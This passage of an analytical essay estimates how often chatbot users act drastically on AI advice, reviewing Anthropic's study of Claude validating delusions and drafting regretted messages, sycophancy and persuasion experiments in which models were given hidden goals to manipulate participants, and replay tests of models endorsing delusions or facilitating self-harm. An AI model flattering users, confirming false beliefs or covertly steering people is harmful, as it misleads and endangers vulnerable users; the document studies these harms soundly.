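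3. Opus then wrote a short description of what Claude and the user had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, with illustrative phrases in place of verbatim quotations. This allowed the researchers to study patterns without reading private chats.

In the first step, Haiku also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because Anthropic didn't think Claude should empower such people. If a man told Claude that he planned to kill somebody, Haiku would presumably have removed the conversation, whatever Claude replied. A case like Chail's might therefore never have reached the second step, which makes the study a poor guide to how often chatbots encourage violence.

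Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical severe case, Claude confirms that the user is a prophet or the target of a surveillance plot, and the user hardly questions it. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), and actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018% (about 270), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016% to 0.021%. The team found no actualized value judgement distortion.

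Opus looked for actualized distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that came true. The team's analysis of patterns covers 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion and 13,172 for action distortion. If those are all the moderate and severe cases, roughly one in ten of the first group and one in 50 of the second showed signs of actualization.

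The 0.076% is the share of conversations in which Claude behaved badly, while OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of weekly users who seemed unwell, so the two similar figures are unrelated.

### What the users did

Most of the regretted acts were messages. Sharma and colleagues summarize about 50 cases of actualized action distortion and describe people who sent texts that Claude had drafted or coached them to write to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Some lost a relationship or were blocked as a result.

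Actions based on false beliefs were more varied and sometimes more serious. Users cancelled subscriptions, filed documents, ended relationships, moved away and confronted people they thought were conspirators. Some lost money or ran into legal trouble. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

Few of these acts fit the definition of a drastic action. Sending an embarrassing text to a former girlfriend or cancelling a subscription doesn't. Moving away might if it meant giving up a home, as might ending a relationship if it was a marriage. Sharma and colleagues don't break down the cases by type of act, so it's impossible to calculate a rate of drastic action from the 0.018% or the 0.048%. Some of the people counted in the larger figure may only have announced a new belief.

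The study's measure can also miss drastic acts. In one group of chats about workplace conflicts, Claude called colleagues toxic or cowardly, and users made decisions on that basis, including decisions to resign. Yet the study recorded no actualized value judgement distortion, because it could detect this only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. Someone who resigned because Claude told him to, and was pleased about it, would show no distortion by this measure, even though he had followed a consequential suggestion.

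### Is the true rate higher?

Sharma and colleagues call their figures for actualized distortion a likely lower bound. A user who acts on Claude's advice and regrets it may never come back to say so, or may return in a new chat, which the classifier would assess separately from the first. A user who still holds a false belief has no reason to express regret. The problem is worse for the gravest acts, because a person who dies or goes to hospital is especially unlikely to report back to Claude.

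Users' ratings support part of this argument. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with actualized reality distortion received more approval than average, while those with actualized action distortion received much less. Users can apparently tell when they have sent a message they shouldn't have, but they tend to approve of conversations that left them with a false belief.

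The figures are a lower bound only if the cases found are real, and the evidence for that is thin. To test the main ratings, a human labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, which is decent for such vague categories. But for actualized distortion, the team only adjusted the instructions until the results matched its own judgement on a few known examples.

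Sharma and colleagues argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations than it did. This shows that false alarms are rare among all conversations, but not that they are rare among the flagged ones, as in the invented example. If Opus wrongly saw a regretted act in just 2% of the 13,172 conversations with the potential for one, it would produce about 260 false cases, nearly the entire total. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for the classifier's mistakes. Many of the cases are probably genuine, because the summaries quote phrases of regret that are hard to misread, but Sharma and colleagues say the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

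Cases missed at the screening step matter less. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku screened out about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Correcting for that would raise the rates by about a seventh.

I can't neatly reduce this to a single number, but the missed acts probably outweigh the false alarms for action distortion.

### The summer of 2025 at another company

The same study partly tests whether the mid-2025 cluster of reported delusions was limited to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Signs of actualized distortion also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the year.

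Claude users had neither GPT-4o nor ChatGPT's memory, so something else must explain their part of the rise. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but a new model would probably cause a sudden jump, and the increase built up over several months. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in chatbots.

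However, rated conversations are an unrepresentative sample. As models make fewer obvious errors, users have less reason to complain about problems like broken code, so emotional chats make up a larger share of the conversations they rate. The Claude data make it less likely that OpenAI's updates were to blame, but don't rule it out.

### From conversations to people

Anthropic's rates are per conversation, and the rate per user could be far higher or not much different. Suppose, as another invented example, that every user has five conversations a week, or 260 a year. At 0.048%, the average user would have 0.125 conversations a year with actualized reality distortion. If these conversations were spread randomly among users, about 12% of users would have at least one in a year. If each affected user had 50 a year, only 0.25% of users would be affected.

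The cases are more likely to be concentrated among fewer people, since a person in a delusional spiral may return to the same belief in chat after chat. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how concentrated they are, and Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation. They suggest that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, though the number of people involved could be much smaller. The estimate also assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude, which the study gives no reason to believe.

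Chatbots have little occasion to propose anything drastic in most conversations. About 40% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A rate based only on personal conversations may therefore be more informative.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) provides one possible denominator. Of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, 2.9% were "affective", meaning that people came to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, such as relationship advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. If all the actualized distortion had occurred in affective conversations, it would have affected about one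 in 60 of them through beliefs and one in 160 through actions.

Those are generous upper estimates of the share detected, because some of the cases surely arose outside emotional conversations. A man investigating a property fraud conspiracy with Claude, for example, isn't necessarily looking for emotional support. The two samples are also eight months apart. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that no emotional category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample, so a few heavy users didn't produce the 2.9%. Because the sample includes only some of each person's chats, the share of people who have an emotional conversation at some point in a year must be well above 2.9%.

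Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides a newer and somewhat better denominator. The company kept one conversation per user, about 639,000 in all, and found that roughly 6% asked what the user should do in their personal life. Health and careers made up just over half of these, followed by relationships and money. Someone might decide to stop a drug or leave a job in such a conversation, and many have no emotional tone that the earlier study would have picked up. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, rising to 25% on relationships and 38% on spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they did not.

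In only about one in 190 of the sampled conversations did a user ask for guidance and get a sycophantic answer. What people did with the answer is unknown. Anthropic acknowledges that a transcript can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead of Claude.

### Who can check the numbers

Both companies benefit if the public believes that harm is rare and falling. OpenAI is also still defending the California lawsuits, and the families' lawyers will read anything it publishes about suicidal users. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. OpenAI opened its post with the 65% to 80% improvement and gave the number of people in trouble further down, as percentages.

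I would not conclude that the figures are false, since some are awkward for the companies that released them. One company reported that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal intent, and Anthropic reported that its customers tend to like the conversations most likely to mislead them. I worry more about selection, because a company decides which questions to ask of its data and which answers to release. It might not publish a study that found many users quitting their jobs on a chatbot's advice.

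Anthropic has made checking somewhat easier by publishing its classifiers' instructions, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chats. *Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom work outside Anthropic, and was accepted in 2026 by ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The conference's reviewers could judge the method but couldn't check whether a given conversation contained a regretted act. Privacy is a good reason to keep the chats closed to the public, but an independent team could still read a sample with the users' consent. Anthropic has also proposed interviewing people after Claude gives them advice, which could reveal acts that no transcript records if the people harmed most were willing and able to answer.

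## Experiments on whether people do what a chatbot says

Researchers had already tried something close to the interviews Anthropic proposed. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults each talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes, then asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with hospital records that show harm from chatbots in one patient in several thousand. Other experiments have put more pressure on participants, and some have recorded what participants did instead of asking them.

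### Ordinary advice

The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used GPT-4o and randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight groups, participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and discussed a related problem of their own. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete suggestions or included the participant's personal details. The ninth group chatted about hobbies.

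At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Someone who talks about board games may well try another game the chatbot suggests, and much of the 75.6% probably reflects the same readiness to take up a harmless suggestion. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

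People with more serious problems were nearly as likely to say they had followed the advice. Among those whose problems were rated "very high" in severity, 62% said they had, and the rate was also above 60% for high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that compliance didn't reliably fall as the stakes rose, and they worry that users don't become more careful when more depends on the answer.

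That would matter a great deal for drastic action, but the evidence for it doesn't extend to drastic stakes. A model rated the main advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Only seven participants received advice in the top band, too few for the team to plot. Advice about a severe problem also isn't necessarily drastic, since someone with alarming symptoms who follows a suggestion to see a doctor counts as having complied.

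The advice was also unusually safe. A second model checked each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it, and any that looked harmful were rewritten. The researchers later read the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The filter had limits, because the professionals who graded its training examples often disagreed about what was harmful. Still, the trial mainly measured how readily people follow sensible advice.

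The 75.6% figure is also self-reported. Participants knew what the study was about, the researchers paid them to come back, and "yes" was the answer that would please the researchers.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used real money instead. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. Participants found the AI much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but it made no clear difference to what they gave. The average gift was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. With only about 140 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from the AI lowering gifts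 by about £10 to raising them by £1.

The most likely explanation is that the AI mostly went along with people. It affirmed the participant's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This supports the earlier finding that models are more sycophantic than humans, which rested largely on comparisons with Reddit, where people often go to argue. When the AI suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as for human advisers. Yet when Maier and colleagues had the model make the decision itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times.

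A study can find no average effect even when a few participants completely change their plans, and those few are the relevant ones for a report on drastic action. After talking to the AI, two people cut their planned gifts, one by £73 and the other by £96. Three who talked to a human changed theirs by more than £50. Nobody can say whether the advice caused these changes.

### Advice that takes the user's side

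A chatbot that agrees with people can still change what they intend to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives effect sizes for an early version of the experiments that Stanford described when they were published in *Science*. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set either to take their side or not to. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

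Willingness was about half a point (10%) lower after the sycophantic model. Among 804 other people who only read about an invented quarrel and one AI reply, the drop was 28%. People's belief that they had been in the right rose by 25% in the live chats and 62% in the invented cases. The live figures are the better guide, because participants knew their own quarrels and had views about them before the chat.

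These results compare two chatbots, with no group that talked to neither. Some of the gap may therefore come from the less agreeable model persuading people to apologise, and we can't tell how much. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose minor conflicts and measured intentions, so we don't know who later apologised. The sycophantic model also made people less inclined to act. A friendship may end because someone never apologised, but a count of drastic actions is unlikely to include that.

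### When the chatbot has a goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind gave its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, a hidden goal. The experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for or against a public policy, for one of two investment funds, or for one of two fictitious food supplements. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for the same choices.

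Participants could then sign a petition, donate or invest part of a small bonus, or spend some of it on a trial of the supplement. Those who talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to invest their bonus and sign the petition. They were not clearly more likely to donate or, in the health experiment, to buy the trial or agree to consult an adviser.

The health result is mildly reassuring because several known cases involve medication. But participants found the model duller and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safety training, and the cards in that experiment were unusually persuasive. The manipulative tactics seem to have added little. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30.3% of replies when the team asked for them and 8.8% when it didn't, but people were about as likely to act either way.

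A warning during a conversation can make people less likely to follow a chatbot's recommendations. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants followed an AI's steered recommendations about 72% of the time in test scenarios, and still followed them 54% of the time when a warning appeared during the conversation. Warnings given in advance had a smaller effect, which may have been due to chance.

### Real petitions

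*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether chatbots instructed to persuade people can get them to take real actions. Across two studies, the researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each participant talked with a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI for an average of seven minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to get the person to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. The causes included nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

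The petitions were real, and people counted as having signed only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive campaign updates and submitted the form. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, where it produced roughly one extra signature for every five people the chatbot talked to.

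Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study and eight persuasive strategies in the second. In both studies, the ones that changed attitudes more did not tend to produce more signatures.

With so few data points, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

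Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The chatbot was getting sympathisers to do something they had not got round to doing. That resembles grade 3 on the role scale, where most known cases of consequential compliance fall. Signing a petition against factory farming is far less drastic than suicide, but the comparison suggests that existing inclination matters more than how well the chatbot argues.

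### Competing with professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether professional persuaders could do as well as AI. They recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, and paid them £140 an hour. Participants weren't told whether they were typing to a person or a machine. In an experiment on political opinions, the canvassers moved participants' agreement with a policy by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

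In the next contest, 2,888 participants could each donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The charity was a natural choice because the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the 18 canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, though it also persuaded somewhat more people to give something.

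Communicating by text gives the AI an advantage over human persuaders. In earlier rounds of the project, against champion debaters, the AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Having to type may also have hurt canvassers who normally work face to face more than it hurt debaters. A user at home gets the AI at full speed, so none of this would protect them.

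The effects faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, after a typical gap of ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Fading offers some protection against acts that take months to prepare, but it can't prevent something a person does the same evening. Many of the people in the known cases also went back to the chatbot day after day, so its influence had little time to fade.

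### Replaying dangerous conversations

Experiments on the models alone can use much riskier conversations, because no participant has to read the replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 677 excerpts from real conversations (589 after removing duplicates). The excerpts averaged 19 messages and came from 18 of the 19 people whose chat logs an earlier study had analysed. For each message the user had sent, the team gave a newer model the conversation up to that point and collected its reply. Another model then judged whether the reply showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

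The new reply never went back into the conversation, so each test started from the original chatbot's messages, however badly it had behaved. The table shows the share of replies with each behaviour, in conversations chosen as examples of that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 85% | 37% | 1% | 12% | 32% | 62% |
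| Misrepresented itself as sentient | 81% | 45% | 14% | 27% | 50% | 66% |
| Expressed romantic interest | 91% | 50% | 21% | 31% | 59% | 72% |
| Facilitated violence | 15% | 9% | 1% | 6% | 5% | 15% |
| Facilitated self-harm | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Discouraged violence | 19% | 7% | 51% | 16% | 15% | 21% |
| Discouraged self-harm | 28% | 30% | 70% | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Comparing the models' replies with the original ones is unfair because the researchers picked these stretches of conversation for the original chatbot's bad behavior. Almost any second attempt would look better, and nearly every model looks much better. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, it endorsed delusions in 37% of replies instead of 85%. Some of that drop may also come from running it without the memory and hidden instructions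 that ChatGPT had at the time.

Replayed GPT-4o is therefore the better baseline. Compared with it, GPT-5.4 does much better on everything in the table. Claude Opus 4.7 is clearly better on most rows, Gemini 3.1 Pro is about the same on several, and Grok 4.20 is worse on delusions, sentience, romance and facilitating harm. All the models still often praised or affirmed users. Even GPT-5.4 did so in 62% of replies to the conversations chosen for that behaviour.

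The rows on violence and self-harm are the most relevant to drastic action but have the least evidence. The examples of facilitating violence come from four users, and those of facilitating self-harm come from five. A model that scores low on facilitation also doesn't necessarily discourage harm. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, never facilitated self-harm but discouraged it in only 6% of replies.

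Longer conversations led to worse replies. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41% of replies when it was given 350 more of the earlier messages, up from 30%. Real delusional spirals can run to thousands of messages, so the short replays may make the models look safer than they are. The replays could also make them look less safe, because each model had to continue from another chatbot's worst replies, and a safer model might have kept the conversation from getting that far. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and their developers have released others since.

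### Why compliance is common here and drastic action rare outside

People in these experiments often did what a chatbot said, and some recent models will still encourage users who talk about violence. Yet known cases of drastic action number in the dozens at most, among more than a billion users. Under-reporting explains some of that difference, and the experiments also differed from ordinary life in ways that made people more likely to comply.

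These experiments asked little of people. Signing a petition takes a minute, and nobody could lose more than a small bonus. In the first petition study, influence seemed to fall quickly when an act took more effort. Besides signing, participants could raise money for the campaign by clicking a button up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points but added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. If a hundred clicks puts people off, resigning from a job should put off far more of them, but the click results can't be used to estimate how many.

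Participants were also paid for their attention, which both Hackenburg papers warn would be hard to get outside a paid survey. An ordinary user can close the window when a chatbot starts pressing a cause. Participants may also have assumed, correctly, that a university or government study wouldn't let a chatbot lead them into serious trouble.

In the petition experiments, everyone in the treatment groups talked with a chatbot that tried to get them to sign, whereas chatbots seldom suggest drastic action in everyday chats. The low rate of drastic action outside the laboratory therefore doesn't show that people would refuse if chatbots urged them more often.

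On the other hand, the experiments may understate chatbots' influence on vulnerable users. Their participants came from the general population, so few were in a first psychotic episode or a suicidal crisis, and people in that state may be much easier to influence than the average volunteer. A single short chat also can't reproduce weeks of isolation with a trusted companion.

It would be unethical to encourage participants to stop their medication or leave their families and count how many do. Akbulut and colleagues give this as their main reason for keeping the stakes small. Such a trial would also need to be very large. If researchers had looked for drastic acts among the roughly 2,190 people who completed both parts of the advice trial and found none, they could have ruled out only rates above about one in 730. Researchers could ethically follow ordinary users for a year and ask whether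 they had resigned, left a partner or stopped a medicine on a chatbot's advice. But to rule out a rate above one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 people and no cases among them.

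## Calculating the rate

Nobody has followed 300,000 chatbot users for a year, so any estimate has to start from the cases that became public and correct for what they leave out. The formula is short:

rate = (*K* × *U* × *C*) / *Y*

*K* is the number of known cases, and *Y* is the number of user-years in which they occurred. *U* is the under-reporting factor, the number of real cases for each known case. *C* is the share of cases in which the person would not have acted without the chatbot.

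Most arguments about chatbots are about the rate of acts that would not otherwise have happened, and calculating that rate requires including *C*. The evidence is much better for the rate of consequential compliance, which leaves *C* out.

### A first run with round numbers

Suppose there are 50 known cases in a billion user-years, or 1 per 20 million user-years. If only 1 in 100 cases is known, there were 5,000, or 1 per 200,000 user-years. If the person would not have acted without the chatbot's urging in half of those cases, the rate falls to 1 per 400,000 user-years.

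Chance also affects the count. When rare events happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!. A count of *k* events can be used to calculate a 95% confidence interval for λ. The lower limit is the value of λ at which a count of *k* or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which a count of *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

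For 50 cases the interval is 37 to 66, a rate of between 1 in 27 million and 1 in 15 million, so the reported rate is known to within a factor of two. A single case gives almost no information about the rate, because a count of 1 is compatible with a true expected count anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6.

For example, if Replika had about 1.5 million active users in 2021, the Windsor Castle intruder's case implies a rate between one such case per 60 million user-years and one per 270,000. The data don't support even that range, because the only reason to look at Replika in 2021 is that he used it then. Choosing an app and a year because a case occurred there guarantees a count of at least one. A fair calculation would include all of Replika's other years and all the companion apps whose users never made the news.

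The Poisson interval also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful here. One unusually sycophantic model can affect many people in the same few months, and news of a suicide can influence others. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval.

### How many cases stay hidden

Drug safety is the closest comparison, because doctors also have to notice a harm, suspect a product and report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked hard for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. A system that receives 6% of cases has an under-reporting factor of 1 divided by 0.06, or about 17.

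*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives figures showing that doctors underreported even some very severe reactions, although one Australian centre came fairly close to full reporting.

| Drug reactions | Share reported | Under-reporting factor |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions, median study | 6% | 17 |
| All reactions, middle half of studies | 2% to 18% | 6 to 50 |
| Serious reactions, general practice | 20% | 5 |
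| Serious reactions, hospitals | 5% | 20 |
| Life-threatening skin reaction, Canada (674 cases) | 4% | 25 |
| Anaphylaxis, excluding antibiotics and similar drugs (80 patients) | 47.5% | 2 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre (81 patients) | 71.6% | 1.4 |

When a patient reacts badly to a drug, their doctor usually knows what they were taking and has a form for reporting it. For a chatbot's role in a suicide to become public, relatives have to unlock the phone, think to open the chatbot, read months of messages and decide to release them. Hospital records also miss chatbot use when nobody asks about it, as Lee (2026) notes in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the Tennessee study.

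The locations of the known cases suggest how many are missing. All five of the clear ChatGPT cases happened in the United States. Pew Research Center found that 44% of American adults, or about 120 million people, had ever used ChatGPT, when it had some 900 million weekly users worldwide. Even counting teenagers, Americans were unlikely to make up more than 15% of its users. If people elsewhere act on a chatbot's encouragement as often as Americans do, there should have been about 33 such cases worldwide, nearly seven times the number known.

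A factor of seven could be too high, because Americans may use ChatGPT more heavily than others and probably made up a larger share of its users in earlier years. But it doesn't account for unreported American cases. Multiplying it by the factors from drug safety gives a rough range. The overall factor is about 10 if American families and reporters report as large a share of cases as the Australian skin specialists did, about 120 if they match the rate in the median drug study, and 350 if they match the rate at the worse end of the middle half of studies. The estimates below use 10, 100 and 1,000, with the last allowing for the lack of any reporting system.

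The factor must also vary with the act. WHO's *Suicide data* cites indications that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. Five of the eight clear cases of consequential compliance are suicides, so a similar ratio would imply about 100 nonfatal attempts. There are none among the clear cases and one among the seven possible cases, that of the Californian with bipolar disorder. Survivors and their families evidently keep most attempts private.

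An even smaller share of less visible harms may be publicly reported. Scott Alexander loosely estimated, based on his readers and their friends, that there is one case of AI psychosis per 8,100 people a year, which would mean about 33,000 cases a year among American adults. The New York Times found fewer than 50. If Alexander's readers and their friends are at all typical, this suggests there are more than 600 cases for every one the Times found.

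Multiplying the number of listed cases by a correction factor can't account for kinds of drastic action that are missing from the public list. None of the eight clear cases involves giving up a job, home or marriage, though 31 people in the Human Line Project's reports lost a job and 11 divorced. The estimates therefore mostly cover suicide, violence and stopped medication, and the rate for all drastic actions could be considerably higher.

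Researchers could replace some of this guesswork by comparing lists, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a list from newspapers and courts has 15 cases, a support group's list has 12, and three cases are on both. The first list then includes a quarter of the support group's cases. If it includes a quarter of all cases, there are 60 in total. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Here it surely does, because news stories send families to support groups, so the true total would be higher than 60. The Human Line Project could match its own reports to news stories, but outsiders can't because the reports are anonymous.

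### Why the known cases may overstate the effect

Some cases would look like consequential compliance even if no chatbot had ever changed anyone's mind. At the world's usual suicide rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year. Suppose one in ten of them had told a chatbot about a plan, and the chatbot had answered one in a hundred of those with something that read as encouragement. Then 90 deaths a year would meet the definition, but the chat logs would not prove that the chatbot had any effect. These shares are invented, but even small shares could produce more cases than the public knows of.

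Publicity also changes how people interpret what they find. A mother who has read about other families' lawsuits will search her son's phone for a chatbot and may give less weight to his earlier troubles. Reporters also prefer cases with the worst messages. Hudon, a psychiatrist at the Université de Montréal, set out to map media accounts of psychiatric harm from chatbots because the reports came largely from journalism rather than systematically verified clinical data.

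The number of lawsuits rises for reasons unrelated to how users behave. In early December 2026 a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would be subject to stricter rules on defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If the families win that argument, more people will probably sue, and the count of known cases will rise even if fewer people are harmed.

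Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight states' suits, and private suits prepared by the same few firms may also describe different people in similar terms.

These biases mostly affect *C*, which nobody has measured. The Tennessee hospital study suggests that *C* is low, because the chatbot seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three of the 28 affected patients, or about 11%. That figure concerns psychosis, though, and a chatbot might affect what an ill person does even if it did little to cause the illness.

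The eight clear cases suggest a somewhat higher value for *C*. In two of them, Torres and Gavalas, the chatbot seems to have been the source of the act. If it made the difference in both and in a tenth of the other six, *C* is a little over 30%. If it made the difference in both and in three-quarters of the other six, *C* is about 80%. The higher figure is possible, since people can have suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them, but it requires a large assumption about people who had mostly brought the idea to the chat themselves.

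### The estimate from the public cases

The published user counts give about 1.7 billion user-years for ChatGPT from its release to late September 2026. Other chatbots have users who don't use ChatGPT, and Morrin and colleagues found that only 68% of the Human Line Project's reports involved ChatGPT. Two billion user-years is a reasonable round figure for all chatbots. If the true total is three billion, every rate below falls by a third, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

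The low version uses the eight clear cases, the high version adds the seven possible ones, and the middle version takes 12.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases (*K*) | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Under-reporting factor (*U*) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Estimated cases of consequential compliance | 80 | 1,200 | 15,000 |
| Rate per user-year | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 130,000 |
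| Share in which the chatbot made the difference (*C*) | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Estimated acts that would not otherwise have happened | 8 | 360 | 12,000 |
| Rate per user-year | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 170,000 |

The high estimate in the last row is 1,500 times the low one. The case count contributes less than a factor of two to that, the causal share a factor of eight and under-reporting a factor of 100. Whether a particular case belongs on the list therefore makes little difference to the result. For instance, Focal News reports that the Habib complaint alleges ChatGPT romanticised death after the boy asked whether he should kill himself. If the log contains that exchange, his case could move up to grade 3, which would raise the upper count to 16 and the high estimate by 7%.

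Chance matters a little more. The Poisson interval for the eight clear cases runs from 3.5 to 15.8, so chance alone could have halved or doubled the count.

The low and high versions are both less likely than the middle one, because each needs every uncertain input to push the rate in the same direction. In the high version, a very large *U* should also go with a smaller *C*. Families and lawyers come forward when the messages are shocking, so the hidden cases probably include many in which the chatbot played a smaller part. With a *U* of 1,000 but a *C* of 30%, the high rate becomes 1 in 440,000.

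Data from 2025, the period with the most evidence, provide another check on the estimate. ChatGPT had roughly 650 million user-years that year, with four of the clear cases. That is one case per 160 million user-years before any adjustment, compared with one per 250 million for all eight cases over the whole period. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The dates of ChatGPT's five clear cases are weak evidence that the rate has fallen. Only one of the five occurred in the first nine months of 2026, a period that accounts for more than 40% of ChatGPT's user-years. But if the rate had stayed the same, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing one case or none in that period, and delays in reporting would make a low count more likely.

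### Suicide and psychosis without chatbots

The world's suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the latest year with WHO estimates, according to UN News (2025). Regional rates ranged from 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, with Europe at 10.1. At the world rate, there would be about 89,000 suicides a year among a billion people. Chatbot users differ from the world population, with few small children among them, for example, so the true figure for a billion users could easily be tens of thousands higher or lower.

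That comes to about 1,700 deaths a week among a billion weekly users, even if chatbots have no effect. The 33 coordinated suits, not all of which concern deaths, have accumulated over more than a year. They could all come from deaths that would have happened anyway. They could also come from a 1% rise, or 900 extra deaths a year, if most families never looked at the chats or never called a lawyer. Either case would probably produce dozens of lawsuits.

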